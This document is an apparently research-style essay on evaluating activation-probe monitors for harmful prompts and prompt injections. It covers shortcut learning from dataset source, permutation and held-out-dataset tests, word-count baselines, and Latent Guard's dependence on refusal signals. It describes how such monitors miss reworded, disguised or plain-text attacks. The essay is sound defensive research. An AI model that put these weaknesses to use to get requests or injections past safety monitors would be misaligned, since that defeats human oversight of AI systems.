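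Shuffled labels are by far the easiest baseline to beat. In *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026), a classifier detects unsafe text from the probabilities a model computes when routing text through its layers. Its AUC was 0.875 with the true labels. With shuffled labels, the AUC averaged 0.501 over 99 shuffles and never exceeded 0.523, so even an AUC of 0.53 would have passed the permutation test.

Comparing a probe with one trained on a network with random weights is a harder test because that network still receives the words. It also isolates the effect of training better than a comparison with a different kind of representation, because the architecture and dimension stay fixed. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) notes that comparing different kinds of representation can't separate the effects of training data, objective, architecture and dimension.

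### Whether a monitor needs the stronger test

Someone building a monitor could object that it only has to detect harmful prompts, whether or not training created the signal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a test of usefulness can also produce false discoveries without a null hypothesis or measure of uncertainty.

The objection is right about the random-weight null, though. If the only claim is that the monitor detects well, it is more useful to compare it with a simple text classifier and test it on prompts from other sources. Tsatsos advises anyone deploying a harmful-request probe to recalibrate it and measure its false positive rate on their own data. A random network can still provide a useful warning, because a probe that does equally well when trained on one may be detecting little more than words, and a text classifier could probably replace it.

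If a network with random weights gives the same score, the probe's success is no evidence that the model learned to represent harm or to distinguish truth from falsehood internally. A higher score on the trained model still doesn't establish which concept it learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes truth probes trained only on contexts where the model should answer truthfully. In those examples, the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so the probe could be detecting either property. When the task calls for deception and there are two possible answers, the labels for the two properties are opposites, so the probe's AUCs for them sum to 1. A probe with an AUC of 0.2 as a truth detector therefore has an AUC of 0.8 as a detector of the answer the task calls for. Training could have produced either signal, so a random-weight test on the truthful examples could not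 distinguish them.

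## Malicious-prompt probes trained on 18 pooled datasets

To get far more than a few hundred examples, a developer who wants a probe for real traffic can pool many public collections of labelled prompts. But prompts from one collection tend to share a format and style, and many collections contain only one class. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a study from the security company Zenity, measured how much this can inflate a probe's score.

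The pool has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of them are malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which try to replace the instructions a model is following. Some injections are indirect, meaning the attacker hides them in an email or a tool's output. The benign prompts include ordinary instructions, questions and office emails. For most tests, Fomin merged a dataset of 114 prompts into a closely related one, leaving 17 datasets.

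### One probe under three protocols

The main probe is a logistic regression on 4,096 activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the user's message. Five-fold cross-validation on the pooled prompts gave an AUC of 0.996. The AUC was 0.997 on the official test splits that come with six of the datasets. With leave-one-dataset-out cross-validation, as in the compliance study, the pooled AUC was 0.912.

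The prompts in the official test splits come from the same sources as the training data, so scoring on these splits repeats the test already done with random folds. It isn't an independent check, and the agreement between the two results is unsurprising.

| Model | Five random folds | Whole datasets held out | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
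| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The rounded AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, slightly more than the published gap. Fomin also chose the layer and token position for the other three models by accuracy on the held-out datasets. As with the truth direction, this probably makes the held-out AUCs a little too high, so the true gaps may be larger.

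### What the source alone gives away

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. These 11 datasets contain 61% of the prompts, and for those prompts, recognising the source dataset is enough to know the label.

Suppose a classifier can identify every prompt's source but has no other information about the prompt. Its best score for each prompt is the share of malicious prompts in that source. With the published dataset sizes, this classifier has an AUC of 0.974, but it would perform at chance on a source outside its training data.

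Recognising a prompt's source is enough to reach an AUC of 0.974 because only 2% of the pairs of one malicious and one benign prompt come from the same dataset. The other 98% combine prompts from different sources, such as an attempt to extract a password and an office email. The probe's AUC of 0.996 is higher, so it must also detect some differences within the mixed datasets, but most of its improvement over chance could come from recognising sources.

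The activations contain information about each prompt's source dataset. Fomin trained a classifier to predict the source, and it was right 96.6% of the time with features from a sparse autoencoder and 89.1% of the time with the raw activations that the main probe uses. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

Showing that the probe relies on this information is harder. Fomin found the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the datasets. They account for 9.2% of the squared length of the probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions. Removing them lowered average accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, though it should have raised accuracy if they carried only information about the source. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and fell by 34 points on InjecAgent, a set of injections in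 tool outputs. These directions therefore seem to carry information about both source and malice.

Six other attempts to reduce the gap, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by 1 point or less. Fomin also removed 14 autoencoder features whose weights depended heavily on whether a single dataset was in the training set, and the average AUC on the mixed datasets fell by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore does not claim these shortcuts cause the gap. Removing 14 features is a weak test, however, because many others could supply the same information.

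### Datasets that contain both classes

If single-class datasets caused the whole gap, it should disappear within datasets that contain both classes, because there a prompt's source gives only the base rate. Four of the six mixed datasets have official test splits.

| Dataset | Accuracy from always guessing the larger class | Official test split | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
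| qualifire | 60% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard | 70% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 63% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The first column uses the class proportions in Fomin's pool, which may differ slightly from those in the test splits. The gap is almost zero for SafeGuard and deepset but is 18 points for qualifire and 25 for jayavibhav. Fomin reports an average gap of 12.5 points between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out accuracy across five of the six mixed datasets.

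The sixth is BIPIA, where 95% of the prompts are malicious. Fomin gives an average gap of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, but that figure is inconsistent with the main results. The probe classifies 63.1% of BIPIA correctly when that dataset is held out, so the gap there is at most 37 points and the average over all six is at most about 21.

The choice of threshold doesn't explain the result on jayavibhav. A threshold can cause part of a drop in accuracy when the scores of an entire new dataset are too high or too low, but the best threshold for jayavibhav would improve its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, by less than one point. More likely, its malicious and benign prompts differ in ways specific to that dataset, or its labels use a different definition of malicious.

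Score shifts between datasets matter more for the pooled AUC of 0.912, where 98% of the pairs compare scores from two different probes. Holding out a dataset with only one class also changes the share of malicious prompts in training, which can bias a pooled AUC. That share is 41% without the malicious dataset LLMail and 52% without the benign dataset Dolly. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2025) corrects this bias by also removing a training example of the opposite class each time an example is held out. Fomin's probe is trained with equal total weight on the two classes, which should prevent most of this bias but can't stop a whole dataset's scores from shifting.

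### Which labels may trade places

A label permutation test on this pool can mislead if it shuffles all 105,000 labels freely. Doing so treats the prompts as exchangeable, although the real labels come in large blocks. A classifier that only recognises which dataset a prompt came from would easily pass this test, and a probe that detects only prompt length can pass it too.

Shuffling labels only within each dataset removes that problem, as shuffling within strata does for prompt length. The source-only classifier then has an AUC of 0.974 after every shuffle and a p-value of 1. But shuffling changes nothing in the 11 single-class datasets, because all the labels in each one are the same. The test therefore uses only the six mixed datasets, and a small p-value is not evidence that the probe detects malice in the other 61% of the prompts.

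The remaining option for the single-class datasets is to shuffle the labels of whole datasets, so that all the prompts in one dataset get the same new label. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) used this kind of shuffle to study classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from phone recordings. Each participant had made many recordings, which random splits divided between the training and test sets. The researchers shuffled the diagnoses among participants and retrained the classifier on the same kind of split. For voice recordings from 22 people, the shuffled AUCs were centred on 0.95, because the classifier could still identify each person and output the diagnosis assigned to them. The AUC with the real diagnoses was in the middle of the shuffled AUCs.

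The same would probably happen with Fomin's 11 datasets under random folds. A probe that can recognise the sources could learn almost any assignment of labels to them, so the real AUC would not be clearly higher than the AUCs from shuffled labels. The shuffle is more useful when each fold is a whole dataset, because recognising a training source then doesn't reveal the held-out dataset's label.

*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues, 2021) shows that results can depend heavily on how data are split into folds. The researchers recorded 1,600 hand movements by 40 children, half of them autistic. When they assigned movements to folds at random, their classifier was 100% accurate, but a permutation test that shuffled group labels by child gave a p-value of 0.17. When they kept each child's movements in one fold, accuracy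 fell to 75% and the p-value fell to 0.01. The second result is stronger evidence that the movements differ between the groups.

Forty children allow billions of arrangements, but Fomin's pool has far fewer. The number of ways to label six of 11 datasets malicious is

11! / (6! × 5!) = 462.

Even if the real arrangement gives the highest AUC, p can't be lower than 1/462, or about 0.002. Collecting more prompts from the same sources would not change this minimum. Adding two more single-class datasets, one for each class, would give 1,716 arrangements and lower the minimum p to about 0.0006.

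Even the 462 arrangements are not strictly exchangeable. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) allows blocks to be swapped only if they have the same size and internal covariance. Fomin's single-class datasets range from 400 to 10,114 prompts, so the malicious share of these prompts varies from 22% to 94% depending on which six datasets are labelled malicious. Under the true labels, it is 36%.

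One compromise is to permute labels only among datasets of similar size. Six of the 11 have about 10,000 prompts, and two of those six are malicious, which allows 15 arrangements. The other five have about 1,000 prompts or fewer, and four of them are malicious, which allows five. Combining the two groups gives 75 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.013. Datasets of similar size may still differ in internal covariance, since one might consist of near-copies of a few templates and another of varied questions.

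A researcher can also combine the two methods by shuffling labels within mixed datasets and reassigning labels among single-class ones. This gives so many arrangements that the p-value can be tiny. But the small value could come entirely from the mixed datasets, in which case it would add no evidence about the single-class ones.

### A larger pool of 29 datasets

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) repeated the comparison with 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets, using the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe at the last user token had an AUC of 0.998 in five-fold cross-validation. They then held out each dataset in turn and tested five kinds of probe. A separate AUC can be computed only for the seven datasets that contain both classes.

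The best probe, which uses learned weights to combine activations from all the tokens in the user's message, averaged 0.918 over those seven. It is the best of five, so luck may have raised its average. The linear probe averaged only 0.814, 18 points below its own 0.998.

Accuracy also depended heavily on which dataset was held out, with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with 0.01 across ordinary folds. All five probes wrongly flagged at least 97% of the prompts in APIGen-MT, a benign dataset of long conversations with tool calls. A plausible explanation is that many of the tool conversations in the training data came from injection datasets, so the probes learned to associate that format with malicious prompts.

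Pooling scores across datasets also lowered some AUCs. One small neural network had an average AUC of 0.844 but a pooled AUC of 0.747. The pooled figure still matters to a developer who must set one threshold for all traffic, because a monitor whose scores differ between sources will miss attacks in some and raise false alarms in others.

This pool has 22 single-class datasets, nine of them malicious, so there are 497,420 ways to permute the labels across whole datasets. The smallest possible p-value is therefore no longer a practical problem, although the datasets still differ in size and some are closely related.

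### What holding out datasets estimates

Averaging over held-out datasets estimates how well the training procedure does on a new source, if the new source is like a random draw from the same population as the old ones. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested this with about 103,000 ECG recordings from five sources. They set one source aside as the final test and cross-validated on the other four. Random folds overestimated the AUC on the new source by 0.04 to 0.11 on average, depending on the classifier. Holding out whole sources gave average errors between −0.03 and +0.004, but the errors for one neural network had a standard deviation of 0.14. Holding out sources can also slightly underestimate performance, because each classifier trains on one source fewer than the final one.

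The precision of the estimate therefore depends on the number of sources. Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the held-out AUC, but this assumes the prompts are independent. The Llama probe's accuracy on the 17 held-out datasets averages 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, so the standard error is about 4 points. Treating all 105,000 prompts as independent would give a standard error of about 0.1 points. The true standard error may be more than 4 points, because the training sets overlap and some datasets resemble each other.

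AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist of harmful requests. The probe caught about 71% of their prompts when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, and 45% when Fomin held out both together. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the pool consists of exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. Holding out one dataset leaves copies of its duplicated prompts in the training set, so leave-one-dataset-out testing does not eliminate this leak, although Fomin says it does. Removing the duplicates would probably lower the held-out scores, as Fomin's expectation of a wider gap implies.

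The result also depends on the rest of the pool. When Fomin held out OpenOrca, a set of benign instructions, the linear probe correctly passed 98% of its prompts. David and colleagues got 61% with the same dataset, model and layer but a larger pool. Their samples and training settings also differed somewhat, so the extra datasets may not be the only reason for the gap.

Public benchmarks are not a random sample of future traffic. Researchers pick them because they are available and already labelled, and the attacks in them were often written to be recognisable examples of a category. Real users send prompts that no benchmark author thought of, and attackers change their methods once they know what a monitor detects. So the average over 17 datasets could be too high or too low for a given product.

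A high score on a benchmark's held-out split doesn't rule out frequent false alarms on prompts from a new source. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested text classifiers for prompt injection, including one with an F1 score above 0.98 on its own held-out split. That classifier flagged about a third of the benign prompts in a set from other public collections. Shire and Kim had chosen prompts about security topics to provoke false alarms, so the rate on ordinary traffic may be much lower.

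### The narrower question that random folds answer

Ordinary cross-validation is still correct for the narrower question of how well the procedure ranks new prompts from the same sources, mixed in the same proportions. A company may want this estimate if it monitors a fixed set of internal applications and has labelled prompts from each. Recognising the source is then legitimate, because the same sources will appear in use and the link between source and label may persist. Holding out entire applications would probably underestimate performance, because the deployed probe will have been trained on prompts from all of them.

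Medical researchers have had the same argument about whether to split data by patient. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* points out that random splits are valid when observations are independent and identically distributed, and argues that splitting by patient is not always a valid substitute. A random split is misleading when researchers use it to support a claim about new patients or, in Fomin's case, new kinds of attack.

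### The missing text baseline

Neither Zenity study trains a simple text classifier on the same folds, so neither shows how much a probe improves on word counts. Fomin compares the probe with existing safety classifiers that read only text. At a false positive rate of 3%, the probe caught 60% of indirect injections and Meta's LlamaGuard caught 27%. For harmful requests, the probe caught 64% and LlamaGuard caught 97%. But LlamaGuard was trained on different data for a broader purpose, so the differences may come from the training examples as much as from the activations.

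In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes and naive Bayes classifiers, which count words and short phrases, on the same data. Each training set combined one malicious dataset with one benign one, so each prompt's source determined its label. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. The naive Bayes classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and above 95% for most combinations.

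The probes often failed on new datasets. After training on one set of forbidden questions and a set of ordinary instructions, they flagged between 0% and 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A shift in the scores could explain part of this failure, because these figures use a fixed threshold and HarmBench has no benign prompts from which to compute an AUC. Wang and colleagues also replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, and the probes still flagged most of these prompts. When the researchers rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as benign, which suggests that the probes had relied heavily on phrasing.

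Given these results, a word-count classifier would probably also score very well under random folds on Fomin's pool, since it could recognise many of the sources. The results don't establish how well it would do on held-out datasets. In the compliance study, where both classifiers were tested on 11 held-out distributions, the average margin between them was zero.

### Prompts the language model has already seen

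A dataset held out from the probe's training data may still be in the language model's training data. *Gate AI* (2026) states that three public injection datasets, all in Fomin's pool, almost certainly appear in the pretraining data of modern language models. The paper bases this judgement on how widely the datasets are indexed and does not measure it.

If a benchmark was in a model's pretraining data, the model's activations might reflect that the text is familiar, perhaps from a page that described it as an attack. A probe trained on other familiar attack benchmarks could learn to detect this familiarity and do well on the held-out benchmark, but it would then do worse on new attacks. Neither random folds nor leave-one-dataset-out folds can reveal the problem, because the training and test prompts were both in the pretraining data. A permutation test can't reveal it either, because the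 link between the activations and the labels is real in these datasets.

Pretraining exposure could also distort the comparison with a simple baseline, because it can raise the probe's score but not that of a TF-IDF classifier, which learns only from the training folds. Fomin's results show no clear sign of this. *Gate AI* names three datasets, including SafeGuard and BIPIA. Of the six mixed datasets, SafeGuard had the highest held-out AUC (0.994) and BIPIA had the lowest (0.655). A more direct check is to test the probe on attacks newer than the model's training data, which *Gate AI* lists as future work.

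## Latent Guard and word counts when cross-validation scores reach the ceiling

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, trained probes and text classifiers on the same prompts, a comparison missing from both Zenity studies. They tested 38 activation readers, each combining a scoring method, a training set and a token position, on 15 language models. On prompts similar to the training data, almost every classifier was close to perfect, whether it used activations or text. On reworded prompts, a published monitor called Latent Guard was worse than word counts at ranking prompts by harm in all 15 models.

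### How Latent Guard scores a prompt

Zhao and colleagues introduced Latent Guard in 2025, after finding that language models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from their decision to refuse it. They found harmfulness represented at the last token of the user's request and the refusal decision at the last token before the reply. A few fixed tokens between these positions mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Latent Guard uses the representation at the earlier position to try to catch harmful requests even when the model complies.

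At each layer, the training examples give an average activation vector for harmful requests, μ⁺, and another for harmless requests, μ⁻. A prompt with activations h gets the score

S = average over all layers of [cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻)],

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Latent Guard flags the prompt if S is zero or more. Suppose a layer has only two activations, with μ⁺ = (3, 4) and μ⁻ = (4, 3). A prompt with activations (0, 2) has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6, so this layer contributes 0.2. Activations of (0, 4) would contribute the same, because a cosine ignores length.

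Each layer's term is therefore a difference-of-means probe, with both the activations and the two averages scaled to length 1. Averaging over layers avoids having to choose one. The original recipe uses 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered.

### When every setting gets a perfect score

Mishra and colleagues also trained linear probes by penalised logistic regression, using five-fold cross-validation to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty. With 100 examples per class, every penalty strength they tried gave a cross-validated AUC of about 1. They treated AUCs within 0.001 of each other as tied. Each fold had 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, so a difference of 0.001 is two misordered pairs out of 2,000 across the five folds.

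They broke ties by the lowest log-loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. Log-loss keeps falling as the probe assigns higher probabilities to the correct labels, even after its AUC has reached 1. If log-loss also tied, they chose the weakest penalty, and then the middle layer if a tie remained. Simply taking the first maximum in the list would have picked the strongest penalty.

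The strongest penalty gives a very different probe. The weights of a penalised logistic regression satisfy

w = C Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ,

where C is small when the penalty is strong, yᵢ is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless prompts, and pᵢ is the predicted probability of harm. A very strong penalty keeps all the weights near zero, so every pᵢ is close to ½. The sum then points along the difference between the class averages, and the probe becomes a difference-of-means probe.

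On the later test with reworded prompts, a probe reading the last token before the reply caught 40% of harmful prompts under the log-loss rule and 48% under the first-maximum rule. Cross-validation had given no reason to prefer either rule. For a probe reading the end of the user's request, the choice of rule made little difference (26% and 25%).

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, had the same problem when choosing a layer. Scores on held-out training data were near 1 at most layers, so they chose the layer closest to the middle of the model from those scoring within 0.005 of the best. In applications the probes had not trained on, the chosen layer was the best one for three of six models. For the other three, its AUC was 0.04 to 0.08 below that of the best layer.

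### Why a ceiling hides the better classifier

Mishra and colleagues first tested their classifiers on 600 held-out prompts from the same sources as the training data. The activation readers all had AUCs of at least 0.998, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for TF-IDF classifiers and 0.98 to 0.99 for sentence-embedding classifiers, which classify a vector that a separate text-encoding model computes from the prompt. Even a perfect probe would beat a TF-IDF classifier with an AUC of 0.97 by only 0.03.

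The AUC also becomes less sensitive near its maximum. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, moving the class averages from one standard deviation apart to two raises the AUC from 0.76 to 0.92, while moving them from four apart to five raises it only from 0.998 to 0.9998. The second improvement is just as large in standard deviations and could matter a lot on harder prompts, but it barely affects the margin.

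Tests based on errors also have little data when scores are this high. If a probe makes no errors on 200 prompts and the baseline makes three, McNemar's test uses only those three prompts. If the two classifiers were equally good, the baseline would make all three errors one time in eight.

Permutation tests against chance can't rank the two classifiers. With 100 prompts per class, an AUC of 0.97 is more than 11 standard errors above 0.5, so 999 shuffles would give both classifiers the minimum p-value of 0.001.

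A large enough test set can still show that a small margin isn't due to luck, because AUCs near 1 also vary less between samples. But the classifier that does better on easy prompts may do worse on hard ones, as happened with Latent Guard and TF-IDF.

### Reworded prompts reverse the order

The harder test set has 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded without changing their labels. Some harmful prompts use slang, misspellings or technical terms, some include an argument that makes them sound legitimate, and some are disguised to get past safety training. The harmless prompts either are disguised in the same way or contain one or two alarming words.

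The table gives median AUCs over the 15 models. The activation readers in it use the last token of the user's request.

| Classifier | Training examples per class | AUC on reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, original recipe | 100 | 0.62 |
| Latent Guard, more data | 2,000 | 0.65 |
| TF-IDF | 2,000 | 0.75 |
| Sentence embeddings, logistic regression | 2,000 | 0.794 |
| Linear probe | 2,000 | 0.809 |

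TF-IDF had 20 times as many training examples as the original Latent Guard, but training Latent Guard on the same 2,000 per class raised its AUC only to 0.65. Most of its weakness comes from its design. Using the difference of means at a single layer instead of averaging cosines over all layers raised the AUC to 0.741, and learning the weights raised it to 0.806.

The linear probe beat TF-IDF by a median of 0.060, and clearly in 14 of 15 models. Its lead over sentence embeddings was only 0.015, and it was clearly better in three models and clearly worse in one. With 500 examples per class, the embeddings scored 0.80 and the best activation reader scored 0.77. The probe consistently beat the embeddings only on requests that came with a legitimising argument, where its AUC was 0.11 higher and the lead was clear in all 15 models.

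This near-tie is more informative than one at the ceiling because a higher score was possible. Jev, a commercial classifier that reads the prompt alongside a written definition of harm, had an AUC of 0.90 on the same prompts. Harder prompts also narrowed the XSTest probes' lead over word counts on OR-Bench, but the probes stayed ahead there.

### Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate

A monitor is useful only if it catches harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer, so the model's own refusals are another baseline. The model either refuses a prompt or doesn't, but a monitor's threshold is adjustable. Lowering it always catches at least as many harmful prompts but also flags more harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues therefore set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then compared the harmful prompts caught.

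Gemma-3-12B refused 18 of the 536 harmless reworded prompts (3.4%) and 32.5% of the harmful ones. With a threshold that flagged the same number of harmless prompts, Latent Guard's formula applied to the last token before the reply caught 47.3% of the harmful ones.

| Detector | Median share of harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 22.5% |
| TF-IDF | 23.9% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 31.5% |
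| The model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| Sentence embeddings, logistic regression | 32.7% |
| Latent Guard, last token before the reply | 43.9% |

The median gain of the last row over the model's own refusal is 7.4 percentage points. This is less than the difference between the two medians, 43.9% and 32.1%, because the median of the differences need not equal the difference of the medians. The gain was clearly positive in 12 models and clearly negative in none. It was also positive on average for each of the four developers whose models were tested.

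TF-IDF's AUC is 0.13 higher than that of the original Latent Guard, but at the end of the request the two catch almost the same share of harmful prompts. The AUC covers all thresholds, whereas the share caught is measured at a threshold with a median false-alarm rate of 4.5%. That threshold is also fairly imprecise, because at such a low rate only the two dozen or so highest-scoring harmless prompts determine it.

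The prompts used to set the threshold also matter. When Mishra and colleagues set it to allow about 1% false alarms on easy harmless prompts, the linear probe caught 79% of the disguised harmful requests that the models had answered, but it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts.

### Why the gain may come from the refusal decision

The last token before the reply is where the model's decision to refuse should be easiest to read, so a good score there could be an early copy of that decision. Let π be the share of harmful prompts the model refused. If the monitor catches a share r of those and a share a of the harmful prompts the model answered, its gain over refusal is

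(1 − π)a − π(1 − r).

For Gemma-3-12B, π is 0.325, r is 0.95 and a is 0.24, so the gain is 0.162 − 0.016, or about 0.15. Any gain must therefore come from prompts that the model supposedly answered.

But many of those answers were not real compliance. Mishra and colleagues had identified refusals by searching replies for a list of phrases. Another language model checked 135 replies to harmful prompts, all replies containing none of these phrases, and judged that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. Much of the gain is therefore over the phrase list rather than the model's actual behaviour.

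Two other results suggest that the score follows the decision. Directions built to detect refusal caught 40% to 45% of the harmful prompts, about as many as Latent Guard at the same position. Training a linear probe at that position on more harm labels reduced its gain over refusal from 8.2 points at 100 examples per class to −2.5 at 2,000. More labels should have helped if the gain came from detecting harm.

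The most direct check uses prompts that one model refused and another answered. For each model, Mishra and colleagues computed the AUC of its own score for predicting its own refusals on these prompts. If both models had the same score for every prompt, the two AUCs would add up to 1, because the prompts one model refused are exactly those the other answered. Any excess over 1 means the scores follow the individual models' decisions. For Latent Guard on the reworded prompts, the median excess was 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply. All readers with an excess of 0.25 or more had a median gain over refusal of at least 4 points, and none of the others clearly beat refusal.

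Some of the gain may still be real. Mishra and colleagues read the openings of 12 replies to harmful prompts that Latent Guard had flagged before the model replied. In three or four of them, the model complied outright. Testing this properly requires judging the full replies instead of searching them for phrases. Until then, a developer shouldn't treat this monitor as an independent check on the model. It beats every text classifier in the table, but it is likely to miss requests that the model is fully willing to answer.

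### A tie and a clear win against word counts

Wang and colleagues argued that probes should clearly outperform word counts if they detect harm itself, and took the small gap they found as evidence that probes learn surface patterns. But their naive Bayes word-count classifiers were mostly above 95% accuracy, so even a perfect detector of harm could usually have led by less than five points.

Other results in the same study show how easy the task was. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely processed the text, were 94% to 98% accurate. A support vector machine, a logistic regression and a small neural network were all 99.0% accurate, but their accuracy differed on harder prompts. On harmless paraphrases of harmful-looking requests, the neural network was right 90.2% of the time and the support vector machine 82.7%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts,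 which is better evidence that they rely on surface patterns.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that an attention probe far outperformed a TF-IDF classifier at detecting conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probe computes two weighted sums for each token, one for how high the stakes seem and one for how much that token should count. The researchers trained both classifiers on the same set of about 8,000 synthetic examples. On six separate datasets, including medical notes and conversations with tool calls, the probe's mean AUC was 0.916.

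In this comparison, unlike Wang and colleagues', scores were well below the ceiling and the datasets differed from the training data. But the training data may have put TF-IDF at a disadvantage. McKenzie and colleagues removed examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label. That should make a probe rely less on such words, but it also leaves a word-count classifier less to learn. The probe still sometimes responded to single words. For example, it flagged a harmless question about emergency exit doors, but stopped when the researchers removed "emergency".

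Even if a probe beats TF-IDF, a better text classifier might match it, as sentence embeddings did in Mishra and colleagues' tests. McKenzie and colleagues compared their probe with language models used as classifiers. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best of these models caught 55% of high-stakes cases and the probe caught 43%, but the probe needed far less compute.

### Matched twins and word cues

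A researcher can bring scores down from the ceiling by matching each positive example with a negative one that shares its irrelevant features. Kale and Vishwanath did this for probes that detect prompt injections in the text an AI agent reads through its tools. The usual evaluation instead compares moments just after the agent reads an injection with other moments in the same run. A classifier using only position in the conversation and text lengths had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual evaluation.

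Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. The AUC of the classifier using position and length fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. It stayed above 0.5 because an injection usually makes the tool output longer. The median AUC of probes trained in the usual way fell from 0.99 to 0.87 in familiar applications.

Clean twins do not remove word cues, because an attack differs from its twin only in the injected words. Most of the attacks also had distinctive formatting, which made them easy for a word-count classifier to recognise. The next table compares a probe and a TF-IDF classifier, both trained with twins and with harmless notices in the attacks' formatting. The plain-text attacks make the same requests without that formatting.

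| Attacks compared with clean twins | Probe AUC | TF-IDF AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Formatted, familiar applications | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Formatted, new applications | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Plain text, familiar applications | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Plain text, new applications | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Words helped clearly less than activations only for plain-text attacks in new applications, where neither the formatting nor the application's vocabulary was familiar.

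A stricter test of word cues requires harmless examples on the same topic as the harmful ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used 70 pairs, each matching a harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form. Difference-of-means probes on five models had AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on ordinary datasets and 0.701 to 0.860 on the pairs. Word-count classifiers also did worse on the pairs. The probes' scores left room for a better classifier to beat them by at most 0.004 on the ordinary datasets and by 0.14 to 0.30 on the pairs.

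The probes scored the harmful request above the legitimate one in 83% to 93% of pairs. These rates are higher than their AUCs because a topic that raises both scores doesn't affect the order within a pair. But a monitor has to use one threshold for all topics. At thresholds meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests, the probes also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Training on matched pairs restored the probes' ability to distinguish the two in all three models that Schwarz tested this way, so the activations contained the information, but probes trained on the ordinary datasets had not learned to use it.
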